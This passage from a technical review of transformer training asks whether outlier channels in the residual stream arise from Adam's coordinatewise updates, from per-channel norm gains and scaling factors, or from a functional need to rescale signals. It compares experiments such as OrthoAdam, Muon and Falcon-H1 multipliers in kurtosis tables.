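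Freezing the factors at their final values removes the small start as well as the learning, so the control does not show that learning the factors is what helps. In the 36-block LayerScale network, the factors start at $10^{-6}$, so the layers at first add almost nothing to the residual stream. Later in training, a layer's output is on average 20% as long as the stream vector it is added to. The frozen network has the final factors from the first step, while its stored weights are still random. In the shallower networks, the learned factors start at 0.1, so the two runs probably begin more alike. Freezing did no harm at those depths.

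The final factors may also suit only the run that produced them. Under Adam, a factor's early growth depends on how the channel's random starting row lines up with its gradient. If the second run starts from new random rows, the old factors will be larger for some channels than others for reasons that no longer apply.

A better control would start from new random weights and make each factor follow the path recorded in the first run. The factors would still start small, but they could not respond to the new run's gradients. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trains language models of 130 million to 1.3 billion parameters with preset schedules for the layers' factors. These schedules depend only on the layer and the point in training, so they can't show whether differences between channels matter. To test that, one could freeze every factor in a layer at the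 layer's average and see whether accuracy changes.

### How noise and weight decay set the size of a matrix

Velikanov and colleagues propose a different reason for learning scaling factors. Much of a weight's gradient in language-model training is noise from the random choice of batch. The noise makes weights wander and grow, while weight decay shrinks them. A simple estimate shows where the two balance. If $w^2$ is the average squared weight in a matrix, random steps of size $\eta$ add about $\eta^2$ to it each time, and AdamW's decay removes about $2\eta\lambda w^2$. These are equal when

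$$w^2 = \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}.$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 and a decay coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1, a typical weight has size 0.07, whatever the training data. Velikanov and colleagues also take the size of a matrix to be proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. The optimizer's settings then determine the size of each matrix, even if another size would give a lower loss.

A learned multiplier can correct this. Its gradient is less noisy, so it needs little or no weight decay. Noise and weight decay still determine the size of the stored matrix, but the multiplier adjusts the size of the effective matrix.

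Velikanov and colleagues tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model from the Falcon-H1 series, which uses both attention and state-space layers to pass information between tokens. In the first experiment, they changed the learning rate and decay of the unembedding matrix in opposite directions, which changes the matrix's balance size but not its relative learning speed. When they froze the norm gains in front of the matrix at 1, the loss rose clearly at extreme sizes. When they trained the gains or replaced them with one learned number, the loss stayed stable.

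They also ran AdamW on random numbers in place of gradients. The simulated matrix grew exactly as the real one did under strong decay, and almost exactly as it did under weak decay, but the learned multipliers behaved nothing like their simulated counterparts. This is strong evidence that noise sets the size of the matrix but not that of the multipliers. One number was enough to stabilize the loss, so the experiment supports premise 2. It doesn't test premise 3, which concerns differences between channels.

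The second experiment changed the size of the MLP matrices and froze the norm gains in front of all the layers. The loss rose when the matrices were large, and adding one learned multiplier to each MLP matrix prevented this. Even without multipliers, the attention and state-space layers partly compensated by producing larger outputs. In the state-space layers, the larger outputs came from small filters and a skip-connection scale, which can act like multipliers. When scaling factors are removed to test what they do, other parameters will probably take over part of their role.

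### More varied rows and drifting scales

Velikanov and colleagues then gave the matrices separate multipliers for their rows and columns. The row norms of the effective matrices had been nearly uniform within each layer, but with these multipliers they varied much more. Training therefore uses per-coordinate factors to scale coordinates differently, which is part of premise 3.

However, these measurements cover the input matrices of attention and state-space layers and one of the MLP's input matrices, all of which read from the residual stream. Their rows correspond to coordinates inside a layer, so the wider spread is not direct evidence about the stream's channels.

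The multipliers also made the size of the whole stream drift, along with the ratio of query to key multipliers. The final normalization cancels the stream's size, so the layer outputs can all grow together without changing the predictions. Without weight decay on the multipliers, the outputs kept growing, which increases rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic and can make a run fail. A small decay of 0.002 stopped both drifts. Such growth could mislead an analyst who counts values above a fixed threshold such as 6, because the count would rise even if no channel stood out more than before, while kurtosis would stay the same.

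Two other changes affected training without changing which functions the network can compute. The first was a change to gradient clipping, which shrinks all gradients whenever their combined length exceeds a limit. Single multipliers on whole matrices at first brought no benefit or even did harm, because early in training their gradients were large enough to trigger clipping for the whole network. Leaving these gradients out of the combined length solved the problem. The second change, adding row multipliers to the unembedding, one for each token's score, made the model worse. Velikanov and colleagues suspect that these multipliers let the model fit the overall frequency of each token too easily, so that it learned less in its other layers.

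### Similar gains under Adam and Muon

In a longer test, Velikanov and colleagues trained the model on 200 billion tokens and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. Row and column multipliers raised the average by 1.21 points with Adam, from 30.80 to 32.01, and by 1.10 points with Muon, from 31.88 to 32.98. The multipliers helped about as much as switching from Adam to Muon, which added 1.08 points without them. Most of the improvement came from reasoning and mathematics, and very little from tests of knowledge such as ARC-Challenge. In a related set of runs, the advantage in loss kept growing while the learning rate was constant and shrank slightly when the learning rate fell at the end.

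Muon, unlike Adam, does not favour any axis. If the multipliers only repaired a fault in Adam's separate treatment of each weight, they should help much less under Muon. The second MLP experiment also gave nearly identical results with both optimizers. The balance of noise and decay explains why, since it requires only weight decay and steps of roughly constant size, which both optimizers have. The benefits of a split weight therefore do not come from Adam alone, at least for these multipliers.

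A higher benchmark score doesn't show whether Adam alone causes outlier channels, but the result complicates one way of testing this, which is to replace Adam with Muon. The replacement removes one source of dependence on the axes, but per-channel multipliers reintroduce that dependence. Training recipes also usually leave vectors of gains or multipliers to Adam, because Muon works on matrices. A "Muon" run with norm gains can therefore still contain per-channel factors with coordinatewise updates. A clean test of Adam's contribution has to control the scaling factors as well as the optimizer.

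### Later tests in language models

TII, the Abu Dhabi institute that develops the Falcon models, has since used learnable multipliers with Muon in all its Falcon-H1-Tiny models, the smallest of which have 90 million parameters. Before adopting them, it compared Muon with and without multipliers over 200 billion tokens and found improvements on most benchmarks. This extends the result to smaller models, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same organization.

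LayerScale did less well in an independent test. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) added it to a 24-layer language model with 1.2 billion parameters and trained it with AdamW. The average score on 12 benchmarks fell from 48.3% to 47.4%. Scores from three runs of the unmodified model with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the drop is about 4.4 standard deviations.

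Only one run used LayerScale, and its learning rate was not tuned. Its factors started at $10^{-4}$, ten times the value that Touvron and colleagues used at this depth. The result is evidence that adding foldable factors can make the outcome worse as well as better, but it does not prove that LayerScale is bad for language models.

Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, compared using one learned gain and one learned offset per normalization with using separate values for every channel. In their architecture, trained with AdamW, the single values worked better in models of 24 to 96 layers, and the improvement was largest in the deepest models, the opposite of LayerScale's pattern. But this architecture normalizes the residual stream after each addition, so unequal gains there can't in general be folded away. The two versions can therefore compute different functions,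 and the difference in performance may have nothing to do with how training treats a split weight.

Premise 2 has experimental support under both Adam and Muon. Premise 3 has partial support, from LayerScale's advantage over a single factor and from the more varied rows in the Falcon model. None of these experiments measured whether the residual stream had a privileged basis. Touvron and colleagues compared the lengths of whole layer outputs, and Velikanov and colleagues measured the sizes of matrices, rows and outputs. Neither group calculated kurtosis across the stream's channels or counted outliers.

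## Do outlier channels come from the optimizer or from the scalars?

Premise 4 is that per-channel factors leave a privileged basis in the finished network. Testing it means training networks with and without such factors and comparing their residual stream channels after training. The closest experiments use norm gains instead of LayerScale, because nearly every language model has norm gains. They also vary the optimizer, because Adam depends on the channel axes even in a network without per-channel scalars. If either Adam or the scalars alone can produce outlier channels, removing only one may change little, so the most informative experiments vary both.

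### Why kurtosis values differ between papers

These experiments all measure outliers by kurtosis but compute it in different ways. Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues compute it for one token at a time, whereas He and colleagues use each channel's root mean square over many tokens. Other papers report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that Gaussian noise scores 0. One of them, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives a formula that doesn't specify whether the calculation covers one token or many.

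That last choice can change the result far more than subtracting 3. Suppose a stream has 1,000 channels of Gaussian noise with variance 1, and at one of 100 tokens, a single channel has 1,000 added to it. The per-token kurtosis is 996 at that token and 3 at the other 99, for an average of 13. The measure used by He and colleagues gives about 827, because the one huge value dominates its channel's root mean square. Pooling all 100,000 numbers gives about 83,000. Transformers often have their most extreme values at a single token, the first one. Kurtosis values are therefore comparable within a paper but not between papers.

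Much of this research aims at quantization, which stores numbers in very few bits. Outliers make this harder because they stretch the range that those bits must cover. However, *Beyond Outliers* compared models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained with six optimizers and found that kurtosis failed to predict which optimizer's models would degrade least under quantization. This section uses kurtosis only to detect whether the channel axes differ from random directions.

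### Training without per-channel gains

In their 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned gain for all channels and doesn't subtract the mean, so no part of the network's computation favours any axis of the residual stream. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed.

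He and colleagues trained models of about 130 million parameters on code, using LayerNorm, RMSNorm, and RMSNorm without its trainable gain. All of them developed outliers, and the version without the gain had the highest kurtosis.

A network trained with Adam can therefore develop outlier channels without per-channel gains. The unusual LayerNorm gains that *BERT Busters* found in BERT may still accompany or strengthen the outliers. These experiments can't show whether gains alone would be enough to produce outliers, because every run used Adam.

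### Rotating the axes during training

Elhage and colleagues also considered limited numerical precision, an explanation that involves neither Adam nor the gains. When a computer adds a small number to a large one, it loses some of the small one's digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate channels.

To test whether the finished single-gain model depends on its particular axes, the researchers applied random rotations to it and changed all its matrices to match. The test loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotations raised it by a tiny amount on average, much less than the differences between random seeds. The finished model therefore works about as well in other axes, even with limited precision.

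They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the residual stream and reverses it when it writes. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write has its own rotation. Every rotation is next to a full matrix that could absorb it, so the rotations don't change which functions the models can compute. Both models performed essentially as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

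The shared-rotation model still had outliers, but they had moved to the axes in which the layers store their weights, which are also the axes in which Adam computes its steps. Elhage and colleagues looked at the vectors after the rotation, just before they enter the MLP, and found tails about as heavy as the baseline's.

This result supports a broader version of premise 4. The built-in rotation can be folded away, yet it determined which directions of the stream became special, and the effect lasted until the end of training. The experiment doesn't test LayerScale, but it shows that the form in which a network stores its weights can determine its privileged basis.

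In the independent-rotations model, only small tails remained inside the layers, mostly in the early ones. Elhage and colleagues conclude that one layer has only a small effect and that strong outliers emerge when all layers work in the same axes. This helps explain why the same channel stands out in layer after layer, which the equations for a single split weight don't explain. Once a channel is large, it affects the gradients of every layer that reads it, so layers with the same axes could reinforce one another.

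Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely cause of outlier channels but could not rule out another mechanism. A more direct test is to train with a different optimizer.

### Training without Adam

When a transformer with 12 million parameters is trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, its excess kurtosis rises above 100 under Adam but stays near 0 under gradient descent with momentum. Gradient descent needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is feasible for a model this small but would take far too much compute for a large one. If this model's normalization has the usual per-channel gains, the result also suggests that gains alone are not enough to produce outlier channels under gradient descent.

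The two networks reach the same loss after very different amounts of training, which complicates the comparison. He et al. avoided this problem by using an image classifier made only of MLP layers, which learns at a similar speed with both optimizers. Gradient descent again produced weaker outliers than Adam.

In language models without trainable gains, SOAP, an optimizer that runs AdamW in rotated coordinates, greatly reduced the kurtosis. SOAP calculates the rotation from the gradients of each whole matrix and updates it during training. It learns slightly faster per step than AdamW, so slow learning can't explain the lack of outliers. Rotating the coordinates of AdaFactor, a variant of Adam that uses less memory, also greatly reduced the kurtosis.

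Adam's settings also affect outliers. A larger $\epsilon$ in the denominator makes Adam behave more like gradient descent. When He and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ in a model with 7 billion parameters, the peak kurtosis fell from over 600 to under 10, but training became much slower. Lower learning rates also weakened the outliers, sometimes without slowing training.

The effect of the learning rate fits another of their findings. They split the change in kurtosis at each step into parts proportional to the learning rate, its square and higher powers. Kurtosis grew mainly because of the higher powers. Calculations that assume infinitely small steps keep only the part proportional to the learning rate, so they may miss much of how outliers develop. The gradient-flow equations for split weights have the same limitation.

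### Varying the optimizer and the gains together

Kaul and colleagues come closest to separating Adam from the scalars. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, runs Adam on the rotated gradient $Qg$ and rotates the step back, as Maes and colleagues did in their speed tests. Each parameter array has its own random rotation $Q$, which stays fixed during training:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, Q^\top \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

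Suppose two weights have gradients 1 and 0.01. Adam's first step moves both by the full learning rate $\eta$. If $Q$ is a rotation by 45 degrees, the rotated gradient is (0.70, 0.71), and Adam's step in these coordinates is $(\eta, \eta)$. Rotating back gives $(1.41\eta, 0)$, so the weight with the small gradient doesn't move. Adam still enlarges small gradients in the rotated coordinates, but no longer does so for individual weights. In a large array, each rotated entry mixes many original ones, so most of the averages of squared gradients should be similar. OrthoAdam should then behave much like a version of Adam with one shared average.

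The test used GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, trained for 40,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The gradient-descent runs were eight times longer. Most runs added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, the function that turns an attention head's scores into weights. The ordinary softmax forces these weights to add up to 1, but this change allows a head to give almost no weight to any token. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

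| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | modified | 244.7 | 649 | 26.5 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, gain per channel | modified | 230.4 | 629 | 26.6 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single gain | modified | 140.0 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single gain | modified | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | modified | 5.0 | 18 | 25.3 |
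| Gradient descent without momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | modified | 3.2 | 13 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | modified | 3.0 | 44 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, gain per channel | modified | 380.9 | 737 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 | 515 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | ordinary | 323.0 | 726 | 27.3 |

Under Adam, replacing per-channel gains with a single gain lowers the kurtosis from 230 to 140. Per-channel gains seem to strengthen the outliers, but outliers still occur without them. With a single gain, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam lowers the kurtosis from 140 to 3.0, with almost no loss in performance. RMSProp, which keeps Adam's average of squared gradients but not its average of gradients, still gives a kurtosis of 70.5. These results suggest that coordinatewise scaling is a cause of the outliers.

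The two OrthoAdam runs with per-channel gains matter most for premise 4. OrthoAdam scrambles Adam's bias toward particular axes, yet the kurtosis is still 381 with RMSNorm and 188 with LayerNorm. Per-channel gains thus appear to be sufficient to produce outlier channels, though they are not necessary.

There are two reasons to think the gains have this effect through training. First, Kaul and colleagues measure the stream after each layer adds its output, while the gains multiply only the copy of the stream that a layer reads, so a large gain can't directly enlarge the measured values. Second, if OrthoAdam rotates the gradient of the gain vector as it does for every other parameter, it doesn't treat the gains channel by channel either. The channel axes then matter only because each gain multiplies one channel, which breaks the symmetry even under gradient descent.

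Kaul and colleagues also found unusually large weights at the outlier channels, including in the rows of the writing matrices that produce them. A LayerScale factor would multiply these rows, but none of the runs in the table used LayerScale. Its factors usually start small, whereas norm gains start at 1 and act on a layer's input.

### How secure is the inference?

The ablation reports one number for each setup, with no repeated seeds. The two kinds of per-channel normalization give results that differ by a factor of two under OrthoAdam but are nearly equal under Adam. A difference of that size may be due to chance or to details of the normalization. The gap between 3 and 188 is much harder to attribute to chance.

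The runs were also short. After about 42 billion tokens, a model of the same size with OrthoAdam, a single gain and the modified softmax had a kurtosis of 10.1 at the first token and 7.3 at the others, compared with 3.0 in the short run. Models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters stayed at about 3. The longer runs did not include per-channel gains, so we can't tell from them whether the effect of the gains grows or shrinks with more training.

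The run with the ordinary softmax is a more serious problem for the inference, because its kurtosis is 323 even though it has no per-channel scalars. High kurtosis under OrthoAdam therefore isn't a reliable sign that gains are responsible. In the longer run with this combination, the kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 at the others, so the 323 may come mostly from the first token. The 381 for per-channel gains could too, since the table doesn't separate the tokens.

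But the first token can't explain all of the high kurtosis. In a model with the Llama 2 architecture, a single gain and the ordinary softmax, kurtosis at the later tokens was about 170 under both Adam and OrthoAdam. Per-channel gains can't be the cause, because the model has none. Either something else creates a bias toward the channel axes, or OrthoAdam doesn't fully remove Adam's bias toward them.

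The second possibility is plausible because rotating all the entries of a 768 × 768 matrix together would require a rotation matrix with about 350 billion entries, so a practical implementation needs a smaller or more structured rotation. If that rotation mixed only the outputs of a matrix that reads from the stream, for example, Adam could still treat the stream's channels separately.

An experiment by He and colleagues also conflicts with the idea that gains are sufficient. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on about 12 billion tokens using ordinary LayerNorm, which has per-channel gains. The average kurtosis was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP, on a scale where 1 means no outliers. If gains were always enough to produce outliers when Adam works in other axes, SOAP should have left strong ones. The different definition of kurtosis doesn't explain the low value, because a channel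 that is very large at every token scores high on both measures. SOAP's rotations follow the gradients, while OrthoAdam's are random. This difference may matter, but neither experiment tested it.

Gradient descent with per-channel gains would be a cleaner test, since it removes Adam without relying on a rotation. The table has no such run because both of its gradient-descent models use a single gain. The evidence that gains are sufficient therefore depends on OrthoAdam working as intended.

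### A larger test with Muon

Park and colleagues trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, varying the norm gains and the optimizer. They replaced Adam with Muon, which doesn't favour any axes. Most of their Muon runs still used Adam for the embedding tables, because Muon is slower on these large tables.

They also tested an embedding projection, which adds one learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. Both matrices start as rotations and can be folded into the embedding and unembedding tables after training. During training, the matrices separate the axes along which Adam updates the tables from the axes of the residual stream, much like the built-in rotations of Elhage and colleagues.

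| Optimizer for most matrices | Optimizer for embeddings | Norm gains | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | per channel | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | per channel | no | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Adam | single | no | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | per channel | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | single | yes | 0.04 |
| Muon | Muon | per channel | no | 361.35 |

Switching most matrices from Adam to Muon reduced the excess kurtosis by only 13%. Replacing the per-channel gains with a single gain then reduced it by another 96%. With the embedding projection, the same replacement lowered it from 703 to 0.04. Both of these replacements kept the optimizer the same, so they are the best evidence for premise 4, at least for norm gains. They also come from a much larger model and longer training than the ablation by Kaul and colleagues.

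The projection also lowered the kurtosis in both comparisons, from 1,575 to 703 with per-channel gains and from 67 to 0.04 with a single gain. It is another foldable addition that affects the privileged basis, although it mixes channels instead of scaling them.

The table does not show that gains matter more than Adam, because Park and colleagues did not train a model with Adam and a single gain. The smaller experiments suggest that such a model would still have strong outliers. The runs also used different learning rates, 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. In the last row, where Muon also trained the embeddings, the model with per-channel gains still had an excess kurtosis of 361. That would be good evidence that gains can contribute to outliers without Adam, but there is no matching run with a single gain.

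Where the kurtosis was measured also matters. Park and colleagues plot activations at the inputs to attention and MLP layers. If they also measured kurtosis there, after normalization, a large gain would raise it directly, even if the residual stream had not changed. Part of the drop from 1,575 to 67 would then come from removing this amplification.

*HiFA4* (2026) describes such amplification in the language model Qwen3-8B. In the model's first layer, one channel of the attention keys has a norm gain of about 34, which raises its values to about 155. This outlier is in the keys rather than the residual stream, and the gain can't be folded into the key matrix because a normalization separates them. This example therefore shows that a gain can create an outlier directly, but not that foldable factors change training.

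Park and colleagues continued the comparison to one trillion tokens. With Muon, a single gain and the embedding projection, the kurtosis stayed low throughout. But in a late layer, the plots show hidden MLP neurons with values of up to about 5,000, compared with about 80 in the model trained with Adam. The activation function gives hidden neurons special axes anyway, so a residual stream without outlier channels doesn't guarantee moderate values elsewhere.

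Later work also finds that replacing Adam with Muon is not enough to prevent outliers. *S2D* (2026) reports large activation outliers under both AdamW and Muon. It also compares three image-and-text models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and finds stronger outliers in those with more extensive pretraining. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than fine-tuning with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. This mixed result is unsurprising because the network may already have had outlier channels before fine-tuning.

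### How the architecture can matter without favouring a channel

Elhage et al. ruled out LayerNorm as the cause because outliers survived when they removed its dependence on the axes. He et al. disagree, because they greatly reduced outliers by removing the normalization itself, even with Adam. Their replacement multiplies each layer's output by a small number and normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. At 1.2 billion parameters, it matched the ordinary design's perplexity, and its kurtosis reached only about 20, compared with over 1,000 in the ordinary model's worst layer.

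The two results are compatible because removing only the gains did not help, which suggests they were not the main problem in these models, while dividing by the vector's size, or something else that changed with it, can still strengthen outliers. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization before each layer and coordinatewise optimizers such as Adam.

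An identity that they derive helps explain how this is possible. Let $X$ be a table of activations with $n$ tokens as rows and $d$ channels as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. With their definition of kurtosis,

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}\left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left(XX^\top\right)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right-hand side depends on the lengths of the tokens' vectors and their similarity to one another, neither of which a rotation changes. The second term on the left measures how strongly different channels vary together. A rotation can therefore only move part of the total between this term and the kurtosis.

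Suppose two tokens both have the vector (1.41, 0). The right-hand side is 16 and the kurtosis is 2, the maximum for two channels. Rotating by 45 degrees changes both vectors to (1, 1) and lowers the kurtosis to 1. If the tokens instead have the vectors (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), the right-hand side is only 8, and the kurtosis is 1 under any rotation. High kurtosis is therefore possible when tokens are similar, but whether it occurs depends on the axes.

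The architecture can therefore raise the limit on kurtosis without favouring any channel, while Adam or per-channel scalars can align the activations with the axes. In the ordinary 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, the layer with the highest kurtosis also had the most similar tokens. He and colleagues found a more complicated relationship with other optimizers, which makes sense if those optimizers don't favour the channel axes.

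The identity also suggests why the softmax affects kurtosis. When many tokens attend to the first token, they receive similar information, so their vectors become more alike. This could make stronger outliers possible, but it doesn't explain why the outliers lined up with the channels in the OrthoAdam runs without per-channel gains.

A single factor per layer can also affect the strength of the outliers. He et al. took the ordinary 1.2-billion-parameter model and multiplied each layer's output by one learned number, which started at 0.1. This is ReZero's scaling factor with a different starting value and the normalization left in place. Peak kurtosis fell about tenfold, while perplexity rose by 0.2. Such a factor can't determine which channel becomes an outlier, but it can evidently weaken outliers that have another cause.

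Storing the weights in two parts may not be the cause of this reduction, because the small factor also shrinks each layer's initial output and, under Adam, initially acts like a lower learning rate. To separate these explanations, one could train an ordinary network whose writing matrices start at a tenth of their usual size, with and without a matching reduction in their learning rate.

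## Whether outlier channels do useful work in the network

The experiments on optimizers and norm gains treat outlier channels as a by-product of training. A rival explanation, which starts with attention, is that networks develop outliers because large values are useful. If so, Adam and the scaling factors might determine only where the outliers appear.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

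Many attention heads put most of their attention on an attention sink, a single token that carries little information and is usually the first. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the attention must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

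Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token receives, on average, more than 30% of its attention. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have one. These heads copy very little from the sink, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. In small models, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with nothing to copy. The sinks moved from the first token to this key, and the loss barely changed (3.72 instead of 3.73).

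The extra key also removed the models' massive activations, which are values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, in a few channels of a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise in Llama 2 7B. In one early MLP, the output $y_k$ in each affected channel is roughly

$$y_k \approx c_k\,(s^\top h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the MLP's normalized input, $s$ is a direction that these channels share and $c_k$ is a large constant. The first token's vector points strongly along $s$, so all these channels become huge together. The values then stay in the stream until a late layer cancels them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes part of this account and instead finds that a single input channel switches the massive activations on.

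Massive activations can produce attention sinks through normalization. Dividing the first token's vector by its overall size shrinks its ordinary channels almost to zero. The result is nearly the same vector whatever the token is, so attention heads can learn to attend to it by default.

However, large activations and attention sinks don't require each other, so the large activations need a separate explanation. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that adding a second normalization after each layer cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The share of heads with sinks hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%), and perplexity improved slightly. When they trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share of heads with sinks fell to 13%, but the largest activation rose to 38,470.

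### How one large channel shrinks the others

Qiu and colleagues propose that large values serve to rescale the other values, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. They study both massive activations and residual sinks, which are channels that are large at nearly every token. Residual sinks are closer than massive activations to the outlier channels that earlier work found in the same positions whatever the input. They also occur in GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with learned attention sinks and no massive activations, so the need for somewhere to put unneeded attention cannot fully explain them.

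Suppose a stream has 100 channels, and 99 of them have the value 1. If the last channel is also 1, RMSNorm leaves the vector unchanged. If it is 10, the root mean square is 1.41 and the other channels shrink to 0.71. If it is 100, they shrink to 0.10. The network can therefore scale all the other channels up or down by changing this one.

The outlier is still about 10 after the division, so it would dominate the next layer's input unless something, such as the norm gain, suppressed it. Qiu and colleagues found a residual sink in channel 304 of the ordinary version of a model with 24.6 billion parameters. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain on this channel fell as low as 0.004, which would reduce a value of 10 to 0.04. The channel therefore affects the next layer mainly by shrinking the other channels.

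They also derive a bound. Let $r$ be the outlier's size as a fraction of the vector's length, $g_{\max}$ the largest gain and $\epsilon g_{\max}$ an upper limit on the outlier's gain. The root mean square after normalization is then at most

$$g_{\max}\sqrt{1 - r^2 + \epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

With a small $\epsilon$, this limit falls towards zero as the outlier grows. In the example with a value of 100, $r^2$ is 0.99 and the limit is about a tenth of $g_{\max}$.

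### Taking the outliers away

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens. Some of the models use gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. This gating can reduce a head's output to near zero without an attention sink.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
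|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip activations at 100 | – | diverged |
| Clip activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Replace normalization with a tanh on each channel | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and a gate after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping the large values made training worse or impossible, but giving the network another way to rescale made them smaller without harming training. The most revealing change is PreAffine, the vector of learned factors before RMSNorm. The network can use it to enlarge a channel only for RMSNorm's division, so the channel no longer needs a large value in the residual stream.

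In the model with 24.6 billion parameters, PreAffine reduced the largest activation from 1,960 to 988, and no single channel stayed large at every token. The outliers still grew sharply during the first tenth of training, then faded. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the factors were at first too small to take over the outliers' role. The trained factors support this, since one channel, described earlier, had a large PreAffine factor but a tiny norm gain. Like channel 304, it was large before the division and suppressed afterwards.

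The gate after normalization rescales the channels directly, using factors computed from the normalized vector. In the same large model, it raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. The most extreme norm gain changed from 0.004 to 0.73, as one would expect if there was no longer an outlier to suppress.

### Does training need rescaling?

The functional argument assumes that training benefits from a way to rescale the residual stream's signals. The algebra shows that a large component of the stream provides one in an ordinary transformer. Training should therefore produce such a component, and the component should shrink when the network has another way to rescale. The results with PreAffine and the gate support the second prediction well.

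The evidence that training needs rescaling is weaker. Apart from the tanh model, the finished runs in the table differ in loss by at most 0.019, and each setup was run only once. Clipping normally also blocks the gradient through the clipped channel, which could do harm by itself.

The tanh result looks stronger, but Sun and colleagues made a similar replacement without hurting performance. Perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003, while Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043, and their tanh model converged only at 0.0005. Rescaling may mainly keep training stable at high learning rates. That would also explain why He and colleagues could remove normalization without losing performance.

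Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why rescaling helps. For sink tokens, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) test one possible reason in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. A sink collects gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and normalization divides these gradients by the size of the sink's vector, so a large vector limits them. When they removed large channels one at a time, the product of the gradient and the vector's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the size of the whole vector mattered rather than any particular channel.

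In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) split the stream of small language models into a scratch stream and a protected stream, which alone determines the final prediction. An outlier appeared in the protected stream too, and Vemula concludes that outliers are probably functional. But the network may have copied the outlier from the scratch stream, since the protected stream receives its contents from the scratch stream through a map that starts as the identity, and both streams had their outlier in the same channel.

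### Why the large direction lies along a channel

Even if rescaling is essential, it explains why some direction becomes large, but not why that direction lies along a coordinate axis and so appears as an outlier channel. The scaling in RMSNorm depends only on the vector's length. A component with 100 in one channel and a component with 10 in each of 100 channels both have length 100, so they shrink everything else equally.

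A useful direction can be spread over many channels. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes one that keeps the gates inside MLPs closed by default. In the middle layers, this direction's cosine similarity with the directions of the massive activations and residual sinks is at most 0.27.

Low kurtosis does not show that large values are useless. *S2D* argues that outlier magnitudes are preventable artifacts of AdamW, partly because rotating the training axes removes outliers without hurting performance. But a large component along a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3 and rescales the other signals just as well as an outlier in a single channel. An experiment must also measure the size of the vector to rule out a functional role.

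The two explanations may therefore be compatible. The network may have a use for a large component in some direction, while the optimizer or the scaling factors align that direction with a single channel. Norm gains plausibly link the two. If the large component lies in one channel, each normalization can suppress it afterwards with a single small gain. If it is spread over many channels, small gains would also suppress the useful signals there, so the reading matrices would have to learn to ignore that direction instead. Per-channel gains would therefore make it easier to carry a rescaling signal in a single channel. This fits the drop in kurtosis that Park and colleagues found when they switched to a single gain, but their experiment did not test this mechanism.

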